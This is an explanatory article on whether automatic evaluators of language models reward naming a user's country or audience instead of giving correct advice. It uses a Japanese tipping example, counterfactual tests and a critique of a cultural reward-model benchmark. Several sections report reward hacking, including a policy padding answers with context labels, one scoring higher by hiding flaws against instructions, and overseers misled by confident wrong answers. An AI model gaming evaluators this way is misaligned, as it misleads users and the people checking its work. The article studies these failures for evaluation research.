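# When AI evaluators reward naming the context instead of getting it right

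## What does it mean to name a context without getting it right?

Developers of large language models rely on automatic evaluators to score a model's answers. The scores help decide which answer a user sees and how the next version of the model behaves. People in different countries, professions and stages of learning often need different answers to the same question, so a good evaluator should give higher scores to answers that fit the person asking. Some evaluators instead give higher scores to answers that mention the person's situation, even when the content is wrong for it.

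Suppose a visitor asks, "What should I know about tipping at restaurants in Japan?" According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *How to Enjoy Tokyo!* (2025), a handbook of manners for tourists, restaurants in Japan do not expect tips and staff will almost certainly refuse one. The German broadcaster DW reports that most Japanese people do not want tipping to become normal. Here are four short answers a model might give.

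| | Names Japan | Does not name Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "In Japan, restaurants do not expect tips. Pay the amount on the bill and thank the staff." | "Restaurants do not expect tips. Pay the amount on the bill and thank the staff." |
| Wrong | "In Japan, restaurants expect a tip of about 15 percent. Leave it in cash on the table." | "Restaurants expect a tip of about 15 percent. Leave it in cash on the table." |

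The right answers help the visitor and the wrong ones mislead, whether or not they name Japan. Naming it adds little, because the visitor's question already did. An evaluator is worrying if it scores the wrong answer that names Japan above the right answer that doesn't.

### Labels and substance

A context label is a word or phrase in an answer that names the country, audience or domain, such as "In Japan". The label doesn't by itself make the content right for that context. Substance means whether the content or advice is correct and suitable for the context.

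An answer can also name its audience without suiting it. Suppose someone who has never invested asks what an index fund is. The answer opens with "As you are a beginner, here is a simple explanation" and continues, "It replicates a capitalisation-weighted benchmark while minimising tracking error." That description is accurate, but a beginner can't use it. The same can happen with a domain. Suppose a parent asks whether an 18-year-old may buy beer in Tokyo, and the answer is "From a legal standpoint, anyone aged 18 or over may buy alcohol." The answer correctly treats the question as a legal one but gets the rule wrong, since the Tokyo Metropolitan Government gives the minimum age as 20.

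Language models can pick up on a context and still answer badly for it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) documents this gap using conversations that never mention the user's country but hint at their background, for instance through a common personal name. The coding scheme in *The Culture Within* (2026) records the two things separately. One field records whether an answer recommends the behaviour the user asked for, and a yes-or-no field records whether the answer presents its recommendation as the custom of the named country. An answer can get a "yes" in the second field whatever it recommends.

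Labels do sometimes help. If the visitor had asked only "Should I tip?", the words "In Japan" would show which country's rule the answer was giving and would expose a wrong guess about the destination. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, treat explicit cultural labels as a surface feature but concede that removing one can make an answer less clear and so lower its score. A small bonus for a label may therefore be reasonable, but it should not outweigh a factual error.

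### How evaluators produce a score

An evaluator is any automatic system that scores a model's answers, and the most common kind in training is the reward model, a model trained on preferences to score or rank answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, where a higher number for the same prompt means a better response. The training data usually consists of pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, explain, developers commonly fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

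probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B.

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The formula does not include people's reasons for choosing. If the answers they chose happened to name the user's country more often than the answers they passed over, a reward model could fit the data partly by adding points for naming the country.

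*RRC* (2026) describes the two main designs for reward models. A classifier-based reward model passes the prompt and answer through a language model and converts the final internal state into a single number. A generative reward model writes an evaluation that ends in a verdict. A judge works much like a generative reward model, but it is a general language model that a developer has simply prompted to grade or compare answers.

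Many questions have no single answer that a program can check. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that rubrics supply the criteria for these questions. A rubric is a checklist that a judge applies to an answer, usually summing the results into one score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes that score as a weighted sum, multiplying the mark on each criterion by the criterion's weight and adding the results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion yes or no. An answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids. Dividing by the total weight gives a score between 0 and 1.

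Scores on the beer question can depend heavily on how the rubric is worded and weighted. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for addressing the legal position, 3 for stating that the minimum age is 20, and 2 for a direct answer, and the judge awards the first 5 only if the answer explicitly mentions the law. The wrong answer that begins "From a legal standpoint" then scores 7 out of 10, while "No, he has to be 20" scores 5. If the rubric adds an undesirable criterion, "states a wrong minimum age", with a weight of 5, the right answer gains 5 points for avoiding the error. It then scores 10 out of 15, while the wrong answer still scores 7.

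### From a score to a changed model

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the top score. An evaluator that gives too much credit for labels does not always cause harm here, because an answer that is right and also names Japan earns points for both and gets the top score. The wrong answer is selected when no answer in the batch does both, so the harm should be greatest on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

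Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers. The evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao set out the usual objective, in which the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight.

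Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, makes small bonuses matter more than one might expect. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of it in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, four of which name the country, and the evaluator adds 0.02 for the name. The four labelled answers score 0.62 and the others 0.60. The average is 0.61 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the labelled answers get +1 and the rest −1. A bonus of 0.20 would produce the same values. In real training the answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, but a small bonus is not necessarily harmless.

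### Reward hacking and spurious features

Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the score was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy that developers optimise in its place. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Under stronger optimisation, the model being trained produces kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and on those answers the proxy can diverge from the objective. Wang and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

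*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the proxy reward to rise while the true reward falls. In one of its test settings, a model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader read the whole response, including these criticisms, before judging the links. A model could therefore score better by not mentioning the flaws in its weak links, against the user's instructions.

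Adding context labels may or may not meet that narrower definition. A policy that learns to put "In Japan" in front of correct advice gains points without improving the advice, but the visitor is no worse off. If the policy also becomes less accurate, because labels earn points more easily than facts, the visitor is worse off and both definitions apply. Measurements of reward hacking need to distinguish these outcomes.

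Spurious features make such hacking possible. Srivastava and colleagues divide the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with people's preferences in the training data. Under their assumptions, the true reward does not depend on the spurious attributes once the question and the causal attributes are fixed. This suggests a test, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states as a requirement: the score should not change when only a spurious feature changes. For example, making the solution to a maths problem longer but no better should not change its score.

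Whether a feature is spurious depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues sort the differences between two answers into material ones, which affect facts, reasoning or the user's explicit constraints, and immaterial ones, such as length and decoration. They make an exception for style that the prompt requested. By the same logic, "In Japan" is immaterial in reply to a question about Japan, unless the question asks for Japan and the United States side by side.

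There is also reason to expect policies to drift toward context labels when evaluators reward them. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation favours surface traits, such as verbosity, excess politeness and formatting, because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A context label fits this description, since a policy can write "In Japan" without the knowledge needed to get Japanese custom right. This is an argument from analogy, and it needs a direct test.

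### Length, flattery and the judge's own prompt

Evaluators have other known faults that can look like this one, and length bias is the best documented. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths questions with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words and a wordier correct answer averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the wordier answers. Several newer ones favoured concise answers, and could rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a label also adds words, so a change in score may come from the extra length rather than the country named. If an evaluator penalises length, the penalty could hide a bonus for labels. Replacing "In Japan" with a neutral phrase of the same length avoids much of this problem.

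Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. If the visitor had written "I assume 20 percent is normal?", a flattering answer would confirm it. An answer can name the context even when the user has given no opinion to agree with, and the wrong answer about tipping in Japan neither agrees with the visitor nor praises them. The two faults may also need different fixes. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representations, but they class sycophancy among the biases that resist such a simple correction.

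The last of these faults lies in the instructions a judge receives. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept 1,520 answers fixed and changed one sentence in the judge's prompt that described what the scores would mean for the model under evaluation. Judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of borderline harmful answers that one judge marked unsafe fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent when its prompt stated that high scores would lead to deployment. A context label appears in the answer rather than in the judge's prompt, so a policy can exploit the fault by writing differently.

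Zhang and colleagues report that weaker reward models' scores were more sensitive to surface changes, including the removal of cultural labels, than to changes in the cultural content. Even if evaluators do reward labels, policies may not learn to supply them. GRPO can reinforce naming the country only if a policy names it in some answers and not in others. Overseers, the people responsible for checking a model during and after training, may also be unable to tell from the score whether the policy has learned more about Japan or has only learned to mention it, since the score rises the same way in both cases. An overseer who does not know the custom may well find a wrong answer that begins "In Japan" more convincing than a correct one that doesn't.

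## How can one tell whether an evaluator pays for the label or for the substance?

A single score does not show which parts of an answer earned the points. Researchers find out by changing one feature of the answer, keeping the rest fixed, and recording how the score changes, a method called counterfactual perturbation. For the question about tipping in Japan, the procedure has six steps.

1. Take the right answer that names the country: "In Japan, restaurants do not expect tips. Pay the amount on the bill and thank the staff."
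2. Delete "In Japan" and leave everything else alone.
3. Return to the original and make the advice wrong, keeping "In Japan".
4. Make both edits together, which gives a wrong answer that doesn't name the country.
5. As a control, reword the original without changing its meaning, for example "In Japan, tipping at restaurants is not customary. Settle the bill and thank the staff."
6. Score all five answers with the same evaluator, question and settings.

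Suppose an evaluator gives the first four answers these invented scores.

| | Names Japan | Does not name Japan | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Gain from being right | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

The label effect is the change in score from adding the label while the substance stays the same, here 0.9. The substance effect is the change from making the advice right while the label stays the same, here 0.6. Real scores are rarely this tidy, so one averages over the rows or columns. Write RL for the score of the right, labelled answer, RU for right and unlabelled, WL for wrong and labelled, and WU for wrong and unlabelled:

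label effect = [(RL − RU) + (WL − WU)] / 2

substance effect = [(RL − WL) + (RU − WU)] / 2

In the example, the ratio of label effect to substance effect is 1.5. Subtracting the substance effect from the label effect leaves WL − RU, because the other terms cancel. So for any four scores, the labelled error scores higher than the unlabelled truth exactly when the label effect is larger than the substance effect. Here the scores are 3.4 and 3.1, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the labelled error a 57 percent chance of being chosen over the unlabelled truth.

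The averages can hide a difference between the rows. Suppose one evaluator adds 0.9 for the label when the advice is right and nothing when it is wrong, while another does the reverse. Both have an average label effect of 0.45, but only the second raises the scores of wrong answers. Reporting the gain separately for right and wrong answers is safer.

The flip rate is how often an edit reverses which of two answers wins. For example, if the right answer leads 3.1 to 2.5 without labels, and adding "In Japan" only to the wrong answer puts it ahead, that is one flip. If the same edit reverses 50 out of 200 such pairs, the flip rate is 25 percent. Unlike score differences, which double when every score is doubled, the flip rate doesn't depend on an evaluator's scale. It also works for judges that only pick a winner.

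The evaluator in the example picks the right answer when both answers name Japan, when neither does, and when only the right one does. It fails only when the wrong answer alone names Japan, so a benchmark without that comparison would not detect the fault.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes such comparisons for style. It presents right and wrong answers in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares every right version with every wrong one. A leading reward model of the time picked the right answer 70.1 percent of the time overall, but only 46.6 percent of the time when the wrong answer had the showier style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66, so adding a clause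 raised the score by 0.19, while being correct raised it by only 0.01.

Their design is an imperfect model for testing labels. A language model produced the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, which shortened the correct chat answers from 351 tokens to 40 on average and must have removed some content too. Deleting "In Japan" leaves much more of the other content intact.

### Why not just compare ordinary answers?

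Comparing the average scores of existing answers that do and don't name the country is easier but can mislead, because the answers that name it may also be better. Suppose 80 of 100 answers that name Japan are right, compared with 40 of 100 that don't. An evaluator that ignores labels gives 4 to every right answer and 3 to every wrong one. The answers that name Japan average 3.8 and the others 3.4, a gap of 0.4 that looks like a label bonus even though the label has no effect.

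Some evidence suggests that naming a context and getting it right go together. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but gave the locally correct answer, "green", when the question mentioned Japan. They then tested seven models on questions such as which of two names is more likely locally, asked either in English after a sentence like "I live in Turkey" or in the local language with no country named. Naming the country usually gave an advantage of more than 10 percentage points, and the largest gap was 68 points.

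A model that knows the user's country probably also names it more often in its answers, so labels and correctness would rise together in ordinary data. This is an inference, because the experiment varied the prompt and measured whether the answers were correct, not whether they named the country. Naming the country in the prompt also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, so labelled answers may be worse than unlabelled ones in some ways.

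The two conditions also differed in language, which makes the gap harder to interpret. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of about 80 models and 13 locales by varying both the language of the question and whether it needs local knowledge. The culture-neutral questions show how much a model loses by working in the local language, and that loss can be subtracted from the result on the cultural questions. After this correction, models had better access to local knowledge in the local language in nearly all settings, often where the raw scores had suggested the opposite. The two-by-two test of labels likewise varies two things independently so that their effects can be measured separately.

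The choice of method also matters for reward models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of the same attributes both by comparing ordinary answers and by rewriting answers. On several leading reward models, comparing ordinary answers gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting did. The paper suggests that some of the reported bias toward long answers may come from how it was measured.

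### How far does a harmless rewording move the score?

The procedure includes a paraphrase because evaluators react to changes that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the prompts and answers of an existing benchmark. A reward model with standard training then became less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4.9 percentage points on reasoning questions and 11.8 on safety questions, with chat questions in between.

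If several paraphrases of the tipping answer all score between 3.9 and 4.1, a drop of 0.9 after deleting "In Japan" stands out. If the paraphrases range from 3.2 to 4.6, the same drop could be noise. Testing many questions makes the estimate of the average label effect more reliable, because random ups and downs tend to cancel. They don't cancel in the flip rate, because random movement in either direction can reverse a close pair. If paraphrasing alone flips 20 percent of pairs, a 25 percent flip rate for labels is only weak evidence of a label effect.

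Some edits, such as putting quotation marks around an answer, preserve the meaning but make the style worse, so a lower score is fair. Wu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on rankings. They apply the same change to both answers in a pair, so that any loss of style affects both, and check whether the better one still ranks higher. To test for the effect of labels, one can add "In Japan" to both the right and the wrong answer and check whether the right one still scores higher.

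Control edits, which are supposed to leave a claim unchanged, also need checking. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some of its control edits were meant only to lengthen a sentence, but the language model writing them inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators saw a changed claim in 67.4 percent. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9 percent. Only 96 of the 190 control edits were used in the final test.

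Replacing "In Japan" with a neutral phrase of equal length can cause the same problem. "In general, restaurants do not expect tips" is a false claim about restaurants everywhere. "In short" also has two words but adds no claim.

### What if the label deserves some credit?

An evaluator can fairly give an answer a lower score without its label when the question leaves the context open, as "Should I tip?" and many legal questions do. The label lets readers check who the advice is for. For example, the words "for adults" before a dose let the parent of a small child catch a dangerous assumption.

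Deleting a label can also change what an answer claims. Zhang and colleagues, who removed cultural labels from answers in their study of reward models, give an example in which "The Chinese value collectivism" becomes "People value collectivism". Because the prompt was about China, a reader might still understand the sentence correctly, but as written it now covers everyone. Readers disagree about such cases. When Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether a phrase that identifies something more precisely changes a sentence's claim, one thought so in 32 of 46 cases and the other two almost never did.

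One reply is to vary the question as well, running the test once with the vague "Should I tip at restaurants?" and once with the specific "What should I know about tipping at restaurants in Japan?" If the label adds 0.9 to the score with the vague question and 0.1 with the specific one, the evaluator is mostly rewarding clarity. If it adds 0.9 with both, clarity is a poor explanation, because the specific question already names the country.

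Another reply is to have people compare the same edited pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They then calculated two rates, which would work equally well for labels:

skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer with the feature

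miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator and the human majority disagree

Skew should be close to the rate at which people prefer the feature, which need not be 50 percent. The tested evaluators chose the answer formatted as a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people often liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15 percent of those pairs. The gap was larger for flattery. AI judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50 percent.

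Both rates are needed. If people and the evaluator each prefer the labelled answer in half the pairs, their skews match, but they could still disagree on every pair.

Asking people to choose between labelled and unlabelled versions of the same answer can't show how many points the label deserves. They might choose the labelled version nearly every time because it is slightly clearer. They should therefore also compare a wrong answer that has the label with a correct answer that doesn't, so that they have to weigh the label against a mistake. For this comparison, the raters must know the custom or have the correct rule in front of them.

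Zhang and colleagues changed the cultural content while keeping the label, removed the label while keeping the content, and paraphrased the answer as a control. Together with the original, these edits cover three of the four combinations of right or wrong content with or without a label. The wrong, unlabelled answer is missing, so the design cannot show whether a label raises the score of a wrong answer as much as that of a right one. Their scores could be used to compare a wrong answer that has the label with a right answer that lacks it, but their analysis instead reports how far each edit moved the score.

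### Adding, removing and rewriting

For a single pair of answers, one with the label and one without, the gain from adding the label equals the loss from removing it. The average gain and average loss over a collection of answers can differ, because answers that already name the country differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, writers may have included the label where it was most useful. Reber and colleagues estimate the two averages separately and find that they can differ widely. For a policy that rarely names the country, the average gain is more relevant, because it estimates how much the reward would rise if the policy started naming it.

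Larger edits usually require a language model, and language models also make unwanted changes, such as correcting spelling, smoothing the grammar or altering the tone. Reber and colleagues' method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of a label, the model first removes it from a labelled answer and then puts it back. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Any unwanted changes that the model makes every time appear in both rewrites and cancel out.

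The researchers tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimates from single rewrites and from ordinary comparison moved further from zero.

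The proof that RATE works depends on two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. Context labels could easily break the first assumption. A model told to make an answer "mention Japan" may add a correct detail about Japanese restaurants, and it may strip such details when told to remove the country. Rewriting twice would not cancel these changes, so the measured label effect would include some of the effect of substance.

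For short labels, it is better to insert or delete fixed words than to have a language model make the edit. *DynaCF* uses such fixed rules to train reward models, but Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these edits can still alter useful content. Deleting the label may also leave other clues to the context. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, had much of the same effect as naming the country. An answer that mentions yen may therefore still signal Japan after "In Japan" is deleted. Such words should either stay in all four versions or count as part of the label.

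An error planted in a test answer should not make the answer contradict itself. If an answer about Japan first recommends a 15 percent tip and later warns that staff will refuse tips, an evaluator may lower the score for the contradiction without knowing anything about Japan. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) faced this problem in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, where they planted reasoning flaws in research papers. They carried each change through the text, captions and tables so that the flawed paper still read smoothly. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as switching between British and American spelling. The planted flaws had no significant effect on the automatic systems' reviews.

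### Why the ratio is not enough

A result like Dycke and Gurevych's would make the ratio of label effect to substance effect almost meaningless. With a substance effect of 0.01 and a label effect of 0.02, the ratio is 2, which looks worse than the 1.5 in the tipping example even though this evaluator hardly reacts to the label. Its main fault is that it hardly reacts to errors. If an evaluator prefers the wrong answers, the substance effect is negative and the ratio is useless.

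Chen and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond ratios. They describe a judge by two numbers: the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 and 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both are useless, yet each averages 0.5. Neither number limits the other, so a judge that ignores every label and every rewording may still be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

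In their experiment, seven judges on average kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of edits that made a claim overreach. The flip rate, meaning the share of edits that changed the verdict, ranged from 21 to 45 percent across the kinds of meaningful edit and from 3 to 8 percent across the harmless ones. The judges were stable mostly because they missed many meaningful edits. An equivalent test for context labels would compare the flip rates for changes of substance, label and wording.

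A fair comparison of judges must also account for how large a difference each one needs before it changes its verdict, because a judge with a high threshold will look both stable and insensitive. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade instead of a verdict and set cut-offs at which every judge was stable on at least 90 percent of harmless edits. They then compared how many meaningful edits each judge detected. The best detected 56 percent and the worst 9 percent.

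The numbers also depend on the errors a researcher chooses. "Leave 15 percent in cash" is a plain mistake about Japan, and a subtler one would probably produce a smaller substance effect and a higher ratio from the same evaluator. Zhang and colleagues' example of a changed cultural concept turns a whole paragraph about collectivism into one about individualism, while removing the label changes only a few words. An evaluator could respond more to the first edit because it changes more of the text. Chen and colleagues kept the typical change in length nearly equal, at about 5 percent, for the two main types of error they compared. A test of labels could similarly use errors that change only a word or two, such as "expect" for "do not expect".

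## Do reward models score cultural answers by the label?

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They took correct answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, deleted the words that named the culture, and recorded how the scores of ten reward models changed. They also tested making the content wrong, changing the language and changing the wording. They report that three models reacted mainly to content and the other seven reacted more to surface features, in which they include explicit cultural labels. But they give figures for each edit for only five models, and in all five, removing the label changed the score less than making the content wrong did. Changing the language moved the weaker models' scores most.

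### The benchmark behind the test

The answers come from the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), which Zhang and colleagues built for the same paper. It has 8,576 questions across four domains and ten languages. Each language stands for one culture or a group of cultures. For example, English covers American and British culture, and Arabic covers Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture.

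| Domain | Questions | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Databases of customs | Which statements about Chinese etiquette are true? |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | How far would a Japanese person agree that technology improves life? |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | Translate a passage into Russian, where a proverb fits |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of offensive text | Reply to an obscene comment about a hacker's arrest |

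Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model succeeds only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues dropped the questions that two older language models both got right, which makes the benchmark harder.

For the knowledge and values questions, a capable model wrote the right answer using the correct reference material. The wrong answers came from a pool of 24 models, each given material about a culture other than the one in the question. A model answering a question about China, for example, might receive notes on American or Mexican customs. A filter then discarded any wrong answer that was too close to the correct reference. In the other two domains, the models apparently answered without misleading material.

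Labels matter mainly in the knowledge and values domains, which make up just over half of the benchmark. In the Russian example, the right answer uses a Russian proverb and the wrong ones translate the English literally, so there is no reason for any of them to mention Russia.

The best evaluator, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5 percent across the ten languages, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.9. Seven of the top ten evaluators were generative models. The best classifier-based model came fifth with 73.0 percent, although a classifier led in English. The top score in German was 85.3 percent, compared with 70.4 percent in Arabic. Values questions were the hardest and safety questions the easiest.

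The comparison between the two designs is not quite even. The generative models' prompt included an instruction to assess whether each answer showed cultural awareness, including knowledge of customs and norms. A classifier-based model gets no such instruction and only scores the answer to the question. Some of the generative models' lead may come from having the test's criterion in their prompt.

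The answer key is also in some doubt. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues report agreement of over 80 percent among three human annotators, who checked 200 questions per culture. Their appendix gives 81.13 percent for the wrong answers, but only 72.48 percent on whether the right answers suited the culture. When GPT-4 checked the whole benchmark, the corresponding figures were 84.77 and 65.09 percent. One can't subtract these figures from a reward model's accuracy, but they suggest some of its apparent mistakes are disputable.

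### Do CARB's wrong answers name the country?

A good score on CARB doesn't show that a reward model ignores labels. Zhang and colleagues did not design it to compare wrong answers that name the country with right ones that don't, and the examples in the paper differ a good deal.

One question, about tipping, asks which statements about Chinese etiquette are true. The right answer is that people in China see a tip as demeaning because it is something a superior gives an inferior. Two of the wrong answers describe tipping as a sign of appreciation, and the third describes a custom of giving small gifts to departing guests. All four answers mention China or the Chinese, so a bonus for the label would raise every score, and the choice between them would still depend on their content.

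A values question about Japan, by contrast, asks the model to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, the statement that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The right answer mostly agrees and discusses Japan's technology and ageing population. The three wrong answers complain about screens, gadgets and lost simplicity without mentioning Japan, so a reward model that only looked for the word "Japan" would get this question right.

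In a third example, about Chinese festivals, the right answer and one wrong answer both mention the Chinese by name, while another wrong answer just says "they". Zhang and colleagues don't count how often each of these patterns occurs. In the knowledge domain, wrong answers probably name the country often, because the models were answering a question about that country using another country's customs. On questions like the Japanese one, though, a reward model that favors the label would look more culturally aware than it is.

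The Japanese question also shows how much depends on what counts as substance. The benchmark treats strong agreement as right because the survey value for a group of 1,353 Japanese respondents was 8. But many Japanese people may dislike gadgets, and an answer that speaks for one of them isn't false. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 cultural benchmarks and objects that many treat culture as static facts or uniform values. That criticism fits this question well but has less force against a question about whether waiters accept tips, and the label test uses only questions from the knowledge domain.

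### Four edits to a correct answer

For that test, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the knowledge domain. They scored the right answers with five classifier-based and five generative reward models, then applied four edits and scored them again. Their example is a question about which beliefs about people in China are true. The original answer begins "The Chinese value collectivism and emphasize harmony and unity within groups." The table shows how each edit changes that opening, with the Chinese text translated into English.

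| Edit | Opening after the edit |
|---|---|
| Change the concept, keep the label | "The Chinese value individualism and emphasize individual independence and freedom" |
| Remove the label | "People value collectivism and emphasize harmony and unity within groups" |
| Change the language | "Los chinos valoran el colectivismo, enfatizando la armonía y la unidad" |
| Rephrase | "The Chinese people's collectivist values place a strong emphasis on social unity" |

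In the rest of the paragraph, removing the label also turns "Chinese society" into "society", and changing the concept replaces family ties with personal space and cooperation with competition. The question still names China after every edit.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good reward model should respond to the changed concept and mostly ignore the other three edits, which they treat as surface changes. They still expect a change of language to lower the score, because reward models usually learn from questions paired with answers in the same language.

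### Which edit moved the scores?

Three models responded mainly to the changed concept: the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and two large generative models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to Zhang and colleagues, surface features influenced the other seven more than the cultural content did. But that term covers three quite different edits, and only one concerns labels.

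For the generative models, Zhang and colleagues report the percentage change in score for each edit. Positive numbers most likely mean the score fell.

| Generative model | Concept changed | Label removed | Language changed | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 34.3 | 11.5 | −5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 14.1 | 4.4 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.7 | 3.9 | 39.1 | 6.5 |
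| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 55.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.3 | 6.5 | 41.9 | 7.2 |

In every row, changing the concept moved the score more than removing the label did. So on average, all five models scored a wrong answer with the label below a right answer without it, as they should. The gap is 22.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B but only 1.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. With 300 answers and no margins of error, the Llama gap could easily be chance. Even a model with a wide average gap may score the wrong answer higher on some questions.

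The three smaller models are among the seven mostly because of the language edit, which changed their scores by 39 to 56 percent. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would have reacted most to the changed concept, as the large models did. Mistral-7B would still have reacted more to rephrasing, a surface edit, than to the changed concept, but removing the label changed its score the least.

In all three smaller models, removing the label had less effect than rephrasing, the control edit, so there is no sign that the label itself raised the score. Removing the label had more effect than rephrasing only in the two large models. For Qwen2.5-72B, it changed the score by 11.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for rephrasing.

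This result is awkward because the two large models are the ones Zhang and colleagues present as robust. Perhaps a more capable model scores "People value collectivism" lower because it is a vaguer claim than the original. It may also give some credit for the label itself. Varying the question could have helped separate these two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

For the classifiers, the paper has a chart without printed values, and its text discusses the three surface edits together, so it doesn't show whether removing the label affected scores more than changing the concept in any of the four classifiers with the reverse pattern. Zhang and colleagues write that rephrasing lowered scores least among the surface edits. That is not true of the three smaller generative models, so it may describe the classifiers. If it does, removing a label lowered the classifiers' scores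 more than rephrasing did, which would fit either a label bonus or a fair penalty for lost clarity.

The abstract claims more than these results show. It says that reward models' scoring relies "predominantly on surface-level features" instead of real cultural understanding, and it doesn't mention the three exceptions. In the printed figures, every generative model's scores depend more on whether a claim about China is true than on the word "Chinese", but a reader could take the abstract to mean that the reverse holds for most reward models.

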